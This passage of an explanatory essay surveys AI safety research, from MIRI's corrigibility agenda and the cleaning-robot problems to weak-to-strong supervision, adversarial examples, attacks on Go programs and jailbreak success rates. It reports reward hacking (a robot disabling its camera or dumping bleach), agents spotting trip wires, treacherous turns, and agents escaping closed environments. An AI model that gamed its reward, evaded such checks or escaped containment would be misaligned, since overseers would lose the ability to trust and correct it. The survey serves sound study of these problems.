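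They also asked how an agent could trust a successor smarter than itself. They called this Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict a smarter mind. The agent needs some general reason for trust, because if it could work out everything its successor would do, the successor wouldn't be smarter. An obvious one is that the successor reasons as the agent does and the agent's own reasoning is sound.

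Formal logic makes this difficult. Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem implies that if a system could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true whenever the system can prove it, then the system could prove every statement, including false ones. In the simplest models, an agent that requires proof can therefore trust only a successor with a weaker logic than its own, which is an obstacle to self-improvement. By 2014, researchers had found partial workarounds in toy models.

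Soares and Fallenstein chose such abstract problems because they expected early smarter-than-human systems to do much of the later research, and they wanted to work on what people couldn't safely hand over to those systems. Corrigibility was the clearest example, since people shouldn't rely on a system that has a reason to deceive them to research how to prevent that deception. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, because plenty of people were already working on it.

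A reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda* on LessWrong doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capability existed, and said that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein had argued in the agenda that theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. They compared their work with Claude Shannon's on chess. Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can use the description to understand what their shortcuts should approximate.

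Engineers then built today's most capable systems mostly by training large neural networks, without any comparable theory of what the networks approximate. Soares and Fallenstein had feared this, but it also supports the reader's doubt, because their theory explained little about those networks. In 2016 MIRI published a second agenda, aimed at advanced machine-learning systems, which it said overlapped a fair bit with both the 2014 agenda and the cleaning-robot paper. By 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and Soares now argues that nobody should build a superintelligence at all.

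The motive for the 2014 agenda depends on superintelligence. A later version has the same motive, although its title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, omits the word "superintelligence". The agenda's usefulness varies from problem to problem. Corrigibility matters for any agent that can interfere with its own off switch, an ability that requires much less than superintelligence. The logic of trusting a successor matters only if AI systems design other AI systems and somebody wants a proof that the result is safe. AI systems have begun to do some of this design work, but AI companies don't ask them for proofs.

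### Priorities for both kinds of system

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which Stuart Russell and others published in 2015, falls between agendas written with superintelligence in mind and those written without it. It accompanied an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. It covered law and economics as well as computer science, and it divided the technical work on robustness into four parts: verification (whether a system meets its specification), validity (whether meeting the specification has unwanted consequences), security (protection against attackers), and control (whether people can still correct the system once it is running).

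Russell and his co-authors discussed all four topics twice, once for the short term and once for the long term, and mentioned superintelligence only in the long-term part. A reader who thought superintelligence absurd could reject that part and still have a research programme.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues went further and left out a discussion of superintelligence. They cited Bostrom's book as an example of extreme scenarios but wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents." They thought such scenarios can make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

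"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set superintelligence aside to focus on problems on which people could run experiments. It was written in the hope that this research would help with both short-term and long-term risks. Paul Christiano, a coauthor, had argued about decisive leads in the *Superintelligence* reading group, and some of his work was paid for by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

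One problem is side effects, such as breaking a vase because a robot's quickest route across a room may go through it. Programmers can penalise the robot for breaking vases, but they would also have to think of the walls, the sockets and everything else in the room. Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for changing things. If the penalty compares the room with how it was at the start, the robot has a reason to stop anyone else from changing the room too. The comparison might instead be with how the room would have been if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. They also considered penalising the robot's power to affect its surroundings. The usual measure of that power counts the available choices and ignores their consequences, so a button that cuts electricity to a million homes counts as a single bit.

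*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned this problem and several others into small simulated tests. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward left out something the designers cared about. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes some progress from a method that treats the stated reward as incomplete. Language models have since changed the problem, because training on much of the internet already teaches them that people dislike broken vases. But nobody can guarantee that an agent will act on this information when breaking something is the fastest way to finish its task.

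Reward hacking is a different kind of failure, because the robot exploits the objective itself. It can switch off its camera if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make messes to clean up if it is rewarded for cleaning. If its designers reward it for using bleach because they notice that it uses more when it cleans more, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

One safeguard that Amodei and colleagues suggested is a trip wire, a loophole that designers leave open on purpose to catch any system that uses it. They noted that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trap and do something less obvious instead. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but their concern doesn't assume superintelligence. Designers haven't solved reward hacking, which still occurs in agents in use in 2026.

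Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work properly takes too much time or effort to do often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but its owner can't inspect every bin. Amodei and colleagues proposed showing a system its true reward in only a small fraction of trials, perhaps 10%, so that it would have to learn signs that are easier to observe, such as visible dirt, that predict the reward.

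AI companies now do something similar on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a chatbot's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that this is useful because people find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. The method works less well when answers are too difficult to judge. One proposed remedy is debate, in which a second AI system challenges the first one's answer and a person decides which argued better.

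Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without making a disastrous error. A cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but they can't list every possible disaster for a system that runs a power grid. They can also let the system make its mistakes in simulation. Developers of language-model agents rely heavily on closed environments for this. A mistake there does little harm as long as the environment really is closed, but some of OpenAI's agents got out of theirs in 2026.

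The remaining problem is distribution shift. A robot that learned to clean factories may use chemicals that are too harsh for an office, or try to wash a dog with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to perform well in new conditions and, when it couldn't, to recognise that it was performing badly. The second requirement is easy to neglect. Some of these researchers had trained speech recognisers that did very poorly on noisy recordings but were highly confident in their wrong answers.

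One mathematical remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new conditions. If *p*₀(*x*) is how often an input *x* occurs in training and *p*\*(*x*) is how often it occurs in use, each example gets the weight

*p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*).

If dogs appear in 1% of the training scenes and 20% of real offices, reweighting counts each training scene with a dog twenty times. If the robot never saw a dog in training, there is nothing to reweight. Reweighting also assumes that the right response to a given input stays the same, which nobody can check without correct answers from the new conditions. More varied training data has helped a great deal since 2016, but unfamiliar conditions still cause trouble for driverless cars and medical software.

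None of the five problems requires a superintelligence, and people with very different concerns have found the list useful. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* defines AI safety in terms of the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, and then discusses the same five problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies them to AI assistants, though it notes that a later survey also counted monitoring and effects on wider systems as safety problems.

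How much priority this research deserves is harder to settle. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that engineers had handled many existing safety problems with ad hoc fixes. When an advertising system starts rewarding itself, for instance, its owner loses some revenue and replaces the system. They wanted a general approach because they expected systems to become more autonomous. Someone who expects AI to remain a set of simple tools might reasonably prefer the ad hoc fixes. The case for a general approach therefore depends on greater autonomy, which doesn't require anything like superintelligence and has grown a great deal since 2016.

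### Weak supervisors and strong models

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", its name for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The team had no such system to study, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak model to supervise a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman model.

Burns and colleagues asked what a superhuman model would learn from human ratings of its work. If the model wrote a million lines of complicated code, for example, human supervisors couldn't reliably say whether the code is safe or does what the user asked. Training on their ratings might teach the model to imitate their mistakes. But the model might already know whether the code is safe, in which case the ratings would only have to bring out that knowledge.

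They trained a small model on a task using the correct answers, then had it label new examples, making plenty of mistakes. They trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see what it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

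If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the large model gets 90% right with perfect supervision, and the student gets 75% right, then the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points in the gap, or half. A student that only copied its supervisor would also get 60% right and recover none of the gap.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. The third task, the closest to how companies align their models, was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, as a reward model does. Students usually recovered only about 10% of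 the gap on it.

Some simple changes to training helped. One also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, it helped to have a small model supervise a medium one, which then supervised a large one. No method worked everywhere, and Burns and colleagues presented theirs as proofs of concept rather than methods to deploy.

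They also pointed out two ways in which their test may be too easy. A large model may have trouble imitating the odd mistakes of a small one, whereas a superhuman model trained on human writing would probably have learned exactly what mistakes people make. The large models had also been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, so the test only had to bring out knowledge they already had, but no one has written text that shows superhuman performance.

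Another difficulty is that calculating the score requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against those answers many times during development, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. With a superhuman model, people wouldn't have the answers, so they would have to choose a method without being able to see whether it had worked.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. This is useful because people can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers, though they would still have to know that the assumptions held. The paper also concludes that the supervisor has to be fairly good already, and that too much training on its labels makes the student copy its mistakes.

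OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. The research continued elsewhere. Anthropic gave its agents the same open problem in 2026, and their 97% is the same kind of score.

Burns and colleagues said that success would be useful before superhuman models exist, because companies could align current models with cheaper and less expert supervision. So, at least in principle, the work could be useful without superintelligence. But a method that recovers 10% of the gap on reward modelling isn't much use to a company that can afford good human raters. Most of the case for funding the work in 2023 rested on the prospect of models that people wouldn't be able to supervise.

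### How much of the field presupposes superintelligence

Three agendas can't show what most researchers do. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to find out in *AI Safety for Everyone* by reviewing the published literature. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for terms such as "machine learning" combined with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from eleven influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383.

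Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers (errors from messy or unusual data), followed by lack of monitoring, badly specified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and data that changes over time. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", which included corrigibility and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. They concluded that AI safety is much broader than preventing existential catastrophe and continues older work on making technology safe.

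The search probably exaggerated this breadth. Statisticians commonly use "robust" to describe methods that cope with noise and outliers, so a search for the word will find many papers on those topics. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive, which should have removed some of these.

The review also acknowledges that it excludes most preprints, work that AI companies publish themselves, and forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. People who worry about superintelligence publish much of their work in those places. The search closed on 1 November 2023, a month before Burns and colleagues published their experiment. The review therefore shows that a large body of safety research is useful without superintelligence, but not what share of all safety research that is.

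It is even weaker evidence about motive. Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. One of their explanations is that most work relevant to existential safety also applies to smaller problems, and researchers tend to describe it in terms of those problems because they are more concrete. A researcher who fears extinction may submit a paper about noisy images without mentioning extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would classify that paper correctly by subject without learning why she wrote it.

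The review and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's finding about how researchers describe their goal can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a field can publish mostly on ordinary failures while its best-known members talk mostly about catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish how researchers would define AI safety if asked from the definition they apply in practice. Most would probably say that it aims to reduce harm from AI, but they often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

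Harding and Kirk-Giannini want practice to follow the broader definition. Researchers on social harms and on catastrophic harms would then work together more closely, and both would have a say when governments ask for advice on AI safety. The share of safety research that presupposes superintelligence also depends partly on which definition is used. If 100 of 400 safety papers presuppose it, the share is 25%. Counting another 600 papers on bias and privacy as safety research would lower the share to 10%, although nobody would have changed what they work on. Whichever definition is used, a count of papers can't settle whether a particular project deserves its funding.

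### Whether methods that work now will keep working

Many researchers hope to do work that helps with both present and future systems. Amodei and colleagues expected the problems they described to matter more as AI improved. Critch and Krueger agree that solving the safety problems of driverless cars, for example, could help with more powerful systems later. But they warn that a technique that works today and fails on stronger systems could create a false sense of security. They think the danger could arise before superintelligence, or even before human-level AI.

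Such a technique can do more harm than having none. Suppose a company with no way to make a powerful new model safe would release it with a probability of 10%. With a technique that had worked on every earlier model, the probability would be 60%. If the technique fails on the new model, and the model has an even chance of causing a disaster once released, the technique has raised the chance of disaster from 5% to 30%. (These numbers are invented.)

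This reverses the usual complaint about AI safety research. In the algebra for comparing projects, *a* was a project's value if superintelligence arrives, *b* its value if it doesn't, and *c* the value of a rival project. If false assurance makes *a* smaller than *b*, and *b* is larger than *c*, the project is the better choice only when

*p* < (*b* − *c*) / (*b* − *a*).

With −50 for *a*, 10 for *b* and 5 for *c*, the limit is 5/60, or about 8%, so only someone who thinks superintelligence is less likely than that should fund this project. The critics complain that some safety work is worth funding only if superintelligence is likely enough, but Critch and Krueger's warning implies that some is worth funding only if it is unlikely enough.

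The warning applies to some methods more than others. Greater capability directly threatens human feedback, which works only while people can judge the answers, and trip wires, which work only while the system doesn't recognise them. It threatens methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs less, since a more capable system will also meet situations that its training didn't cover. Those methods could still become useless if engineers stopped building neural networks, which was Thorstad's worry about all early safety work.

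Companies can also look for signs of trouble in advance. In the experiment by Burns and colleagues, the same basic method recovered more of the gap on language tasks as the student models got larger, but less of it on chess puzzles. So success on one kind of task is poor evidence about another, but a company that repeated such measurements on each new model might notice a method getting worse before it failed completely.

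This would catch only a gradual decline, not a treacherous turn. Soares and Fallenstein argued that people need more than good test results; they also need to understand why a system should be expected to behave well outside the tests. Nobody yet understands a large language model in that way.

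## Adversarial examples in image classifiers, Go programs and chat models

Image classifiers provided early evidence that a neural network can do well on tests and still fail on slightly altered inputs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that a network recognised and searched for the small change to each one that would most increase the network's error. They found changes that people could hardly see but that made the network name the wrong object. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the problem wasn't specific to one training run.

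Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in programs that play Go better than any human, and in chat models. Because the systems studied range from programs that only label pictures to models that some of their makers hope will lead to superintelligence, this research is a good place to check whether, and where, robustness work depends on assumptions about superintelligence.

### How small changes add up

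Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a positive score means "panda" and a negative one means "not a panda". An attacker who wants a higher score, and who may change each input by at most *ε*, should raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one. All the little changes then push the score the same way, and it rises by

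*ε* × *m* × *n*,

where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs.

A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has three values per pixel, which makes 150,528 inputs. Say that the inputs run from 0 to 1, that the average weight has a size of 0.01, and that the attacker changes each input by 1/255, which is one step on the scale that ordinary image files use. The score can then shift by

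150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

Many classifiers turn a score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*). A picture with a score of −3 gets about a 5% probability of being a panda. The attack raises the score to 2.9 and the probability to about 95%.

Random changes of the same size barely affect the score, because the ones that raise it mostly cancel the ones that lower it. If every weight were exactly 0.01 in size, the typical shift would be *ε* × *m* × √*n*, or about 0.015. A classifier can therefore label grainy pictures accurately and still fail on adversarial ones.

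Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network that misread only about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits. When they changed the digits in the most damaging direction, while keeping them easy for people to read, the network misread 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adding random noise to the training pictures barely helped. They then used adversarial training, which mixes ordinary digits with adversarial ones and keeps making new adversarial digits to target the network's current weaknesses. This reduced the error rate on adversarial digits to 17.9%, but the network was still very confident when it was wrong.

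The arithmetic is exact for linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether a deep network also behaves linearly between a picture and its adversarial version, as the explanation assumes. It found that the network does not, and that it is even less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The attack still works on deep networks, so the linear explanation of why it works is at best incomplete. Theorists are still studying the question, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

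### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in a general form. Ordinary training looks for the parameters *θ* that make the average loss as small as possible, where the loss *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is. Mądry and colleagues wanted instead to

minimise over *θ* the expected value of [ the largest *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) for any *δ* in *S* ].

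Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is a change to the picture, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as altering each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. The attacker picks the most damaging change in *S* for each picture. The developer then looks for parameters that make the network perform well on average against that attacker. If the developer can get the quantity close to zero, almost no picture has an allowed change that makes the network misclassify it.

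Nobody can check every change in *S*, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst one by starting from a random change and adjusting it step by step to increase the loss. They repeated this from 100,000 starting points and reached very similar losses, which suggested that other attacks using the same kind of information wouldn't do much better. Under their strongest attacks, the resulting networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection.

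No step in this research assumes anything about superintelligence, so someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can accept all of it. The classifier has no goals, makes no plans and can't tell whether it is being tested. Mądry and colleagues cited driverless cars, face recognition and malware detection as reasons for the work.

Classifiers have become more robust since then, but *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust classifiers are still substantially less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures, although the gap is smaller than it was for the early ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 with known methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. People got only about 90% right in its tests, because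 around a tenth of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels.

### Whether real attackers behave like this

Research on present systems can also assume a threat that nobody has shown to exist. Most defences against adversarial examples assumed an attacker who is given a random picture and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, but found no compelling example.

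Researchers often used the example of a stop sign subtly altered so that driverless cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any weather. Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because signs blow down.

Real attackers have other constraints. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past an automatic copyright check, and viewers won't mind as long as they can see the fight. Neither starts from a random example or cares much whether the change is visible.

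Mądry's digit network had become robust to the changes in *S* but to little else. Gilmer and colleagues tested it against a less restricted attacker, who could change a picture's background freely as long as the digit stayed readable. The network misclassified every one of these pictures. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, typically after six attempts.

They also warned that a defence could make a system less secure if it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, because an attacker could then submit ordinary pictures until the system misclassified one. Reported robustness was often wrong, since later researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than claimed.

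Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, partly dissented from it. He argued that the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find one and repeat it, as an attacker can with the classic small changes. He also thought research on them was useful basic science that might improve security later. His 2014 paper had treated small changes as a toy problem that was easy to score, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder problems, but by 2018 the best solutions didn't seem to carry over.

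His reply defends the research as science but largely concedes the point about security. Whether a defence is worth using depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a developer should prefer a certain defended classifier to an undefended one only if attackers using a specified method are present at least 7.1% of the time. This threshold is like the one for *p*, the probability of superintelligence, in the choice between research projects. But it applies to the probability of an attack, which a researcher can badly misjudge even without assuming anything about superintelligence.

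### Programs that beat every human at Go

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, a free program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Its opponents are always trying to beat it, so a program this strong might seem likely to resist attacks too.

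Researchers trained a program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacking program could query the copy on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It first played against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it started to win.

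The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, making its first choice of move without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass when the attacker was ahead on points under computer Go rules. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

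The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games in which the patched KataGo played without search. When KataGo used search, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

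This attacker is so bad at Go that human amateurs easily beat it. But a member of the team who plays well learned its strategy by studying its games, then used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

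KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training the attacker won 47% of games against a defended version playing at a superhuman level. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions of this defence, and two other defences of their own, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

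In one of these defenses, Tseng and colleagues trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds, so that the defender would meet many variations of the trick. In the other, they built a strong Go program around a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. KataGo's developer suspected that its convolutional network had learned a rule for judging nearby stones that failed on large groups.

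The results depend heavily on how far the defender looks ahead. The table gives this in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move. Wang and colleagues measured the two undefended cases, and Tseng and colleagues measured the rest.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| None | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
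| Practice positions, to December 2023 | New version of ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, to December 2023 | A different trick | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, to May 2024 | New version of ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
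| Vision transformer | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against attacks the defender had already faced but failed against some new one. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Humans find these variations nearly identical and equally easy to stop, but the defended programs had to learn them almost one by one.

### What the Go results say about capability

Several of the researchers worked at FAR.AI, a non-profit institute, and both papers use the results to argue that greater capability doesn't by itself bring robustness. They distinguish a system's average performance from its worst-case performance. If a high enough average guaranteed a good worst case, one would expect to see it in Go, where the program is far better than people, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and good play and robust play don't conflict. The ring trick is also simple enough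 that people can teach a novice to stop it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in more open-ended tasks.

A sceptic can answer that findings about Go programs don't apply to other AI systems. Wang and colleagues say that such programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo learned mostly from games against an opponent exactly like itself, which never tried anything like the ring, so it got little practice defending against one. Tseng and colleagues also suspected this kind of training was the cause after the vision transformer failed too. Programs that train against many different opponents might do better, as might the methods behind the best poker programs, though nobody had shown this for Go.

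KataGo also can't learn during a match, so it plays the thousandth game exactly as it played the first. A person who kept losing to the same trick would presumably stop falling for it or ask for help. A more general system might notice that something was wrong, or its operators could warn it in plain English. However, the companies that sell AI systems also run many copies of one fixed model, and an attacker can practise on those for as long as the company allows.

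The table also gives the sceptic some support. More search made KataGo harder to beat. After nine rounds of training, the separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one attack took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences, so a quicker way of finding attacks might make this defence much stronger.

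Because the programs tested were all extremely strong, the experiments also cannot show whether stronger systems tend to be somewhat more robust than weaker ones. That would take a comparison across many levels of ability. The experiments do refute the claim that superhuman ability always brings robustness, and a company that wants to skip robustness work because its model is so capable would need something close to that claim to be true.

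Neither paper assumes superintelligence, and KataGo isn't one because, like Deep Blue, which Bostrom excluded, it excels at only one game. If anything, the results might comfort someone who fears a superintelligence, because they suggest that even a system far beyond human ability could have a weakness that a person can exploit. The comfort would be limited, because Wang and colleagues found the weakness by practising against a copy that couldn't change or refuse to play, and people facing a hostile superintelligence might not have such a copy.

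### Chat models

Gilmer and colleagues' doubt about attackers applies much less to chat models, because anyone with an account can attack one and plenty of people do. Typical attackers want help with something the developers trained the model to refuse. They can type whatever they like and don't have to hide their changes. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the harmful answer.

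*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models. Jailbreak attempts succeeded 17.2% and 18.4% of the time against two versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, and 30.8% of the time against a Llama with 3 billion. They succeeded 62.0% of the time against a model with 7 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. In these results, the developer seems to matter much more than the model's size.

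In a separate comparison, the same study found that a simple defence, a reminder to behave responsibly, cut the attack success rate from 50% to 10% on the Mistral model and from 45% to 5% on one of the Llama models. These figures are provisional, because the judge that decided which answers counted as harmful had known defects. They also don't show how well the reminder would work against attackers who knew about it and adapted, and most of the Go defences failed against attackers who did so. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider defences inside a model generally brittle.

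Anyone can download these models, and all of them are small by current standards. The rates are therefore weak evidence about the largest commercial chatbots, whose owners can also monitor conversations and block suspicious users. A rate also means little without the list of attacks used to measure it, as the 18 failed image defences showed.

### Whether scale brings robustness

If robustness improved simply because models grew, research on it would add little. *Safetywashing* (2024) raised this problem for safety research in general. It compared dozens of models and found that their scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with their general ability and the computing power used to train them. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. The paper proposes that safety researchers focus on goals that are measurably distinct from general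 capability.

For robustness, the answer depends on who or what chooses the difficult inputs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that image models' failure rate drops by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But that rate is an average over mostly random noise, masks, blurred or corrupted pictures and unusual drawings, few of which were designed to fool a particular model. This matters because, in the linear example, chosen changes had almost 400 times the effect of random changes of the same size.

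Language models show a similar pattern even without an attacker. *FLUKE* (2025) reworded school maths problems and gave them to Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Greater size mostly fixed superficial failures, such as those caused by spelling mistakes. For these mistakes, the paper's measure of how badly a change affected a model fell from 10% for the smallest model to 2% for the middle one, and did not fall further for the largest. For problems reworded with negation, it went from 22% to 17% and then to 18%.

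When somebody deliberately chooses inputs to defeat a model, greater size alone helps much less. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found a correlation of +0.11 between a model's size and the average success of attacks on it, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of a reward model, the kind that companies use to train chatbots. The middle size was generally the hardest to fool, and one type of attack worked better as the model got larger. Neither study tested models close to the largest in size, so the trend could change at larger sizes.

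Deliberate defence seems easier with larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training a language model needs before one strong attack succeeds no more than 10% of the time. Relative to their original training, larger models needed less. But when the researchers trained against a weaker attack instead, no model reached the target. Size also mattered in earlier work on image classifiers by Mądry and colleagues, where a network needed to be much larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary pictures. Even with a large model, developers still have to do adversarial training and choose the right attack to train against.

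In Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a Harvard computer scientist argues that companies will eventually pay for safety because customers will demand it, but perhaps not soon enough. Airlines always had strong reasons to avoid crashes, yet they took fifty years to cut the rate of deaths about a hundredfold. He also rejects leaving robustness to a future AI scientist. Such a system would read web pages and install other people's software, and attackers could tamper with both, so it would need to be robust before anyone could trust its research on robustness.

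### Motive, usefulness and priority

The motives for this research vary more between researchers than between kinds of system. Szegedy and colleagues were investigating odd properties of neural networks, and Mądry and colleagues wanted secure classifiers. Wang and colleagues mention automated trading and driverless cars, but their co-author Russell has long argued for preparing for superintelligence. The Windows on Theory essay forecasts AI systems with superhuman abilities in a growning number of areas within a few years. It also calls for robust models because AI agents already take in material from people who may be hostile, which would be a reason to do the work even if the forecast were wrong.

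The results in all three cases are useful without any assumptions about superintelligence, though some are more useful than others. Robust image classifiers help where real attackers exist, and Gilmer and colleagues showed that this is less common than people assumed. Very few people need a Go program that can't be beaten by a simple trick, so the Go experiments are useful mainly as a warning to anyone who relies on a capable system in another field. Resistance to misuse is useful to any company with a public chatbot.

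Priority is harder to judge, because a funder should count only what the research adds to what would have happened anyway. In an invented example, attacks on a chat model succeed 40% of the time, and the company's next model would lower that to 30% just by being larger. A research project that lowers it to 10% then deserves credit for 20 percentage points, not 30. If scale alone would have lowered it to 10%, the project would add nothing whether or not superintelligence arrived, so both *a* and *b* in the funding formula would be zero. Evidence from small models suggests that scale does little against deliberate attacks, which raises both values.

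A funder who expects superintelligence may value the work more if he thinks its methods will carry over to stronger systems. One who doesn't can decide by estimating how often people will attack the system and how much harm a successful attack would do. If the system is an agent that reads strangers' emails and can spend its owner's money, he wouldn't need a high estimate of *p* to justify funding the research.

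## A driverless car and a hospital warning system: failures in systems already in use

Many AI systems fail without any attacker, and in 2015 those failures worried Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz more than superintelligence did. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Horvitz ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. In the article that raised the complexity objection to an intelligence explosion, they also listed five near-term risks that they wanted computer scientists to work on intensively.

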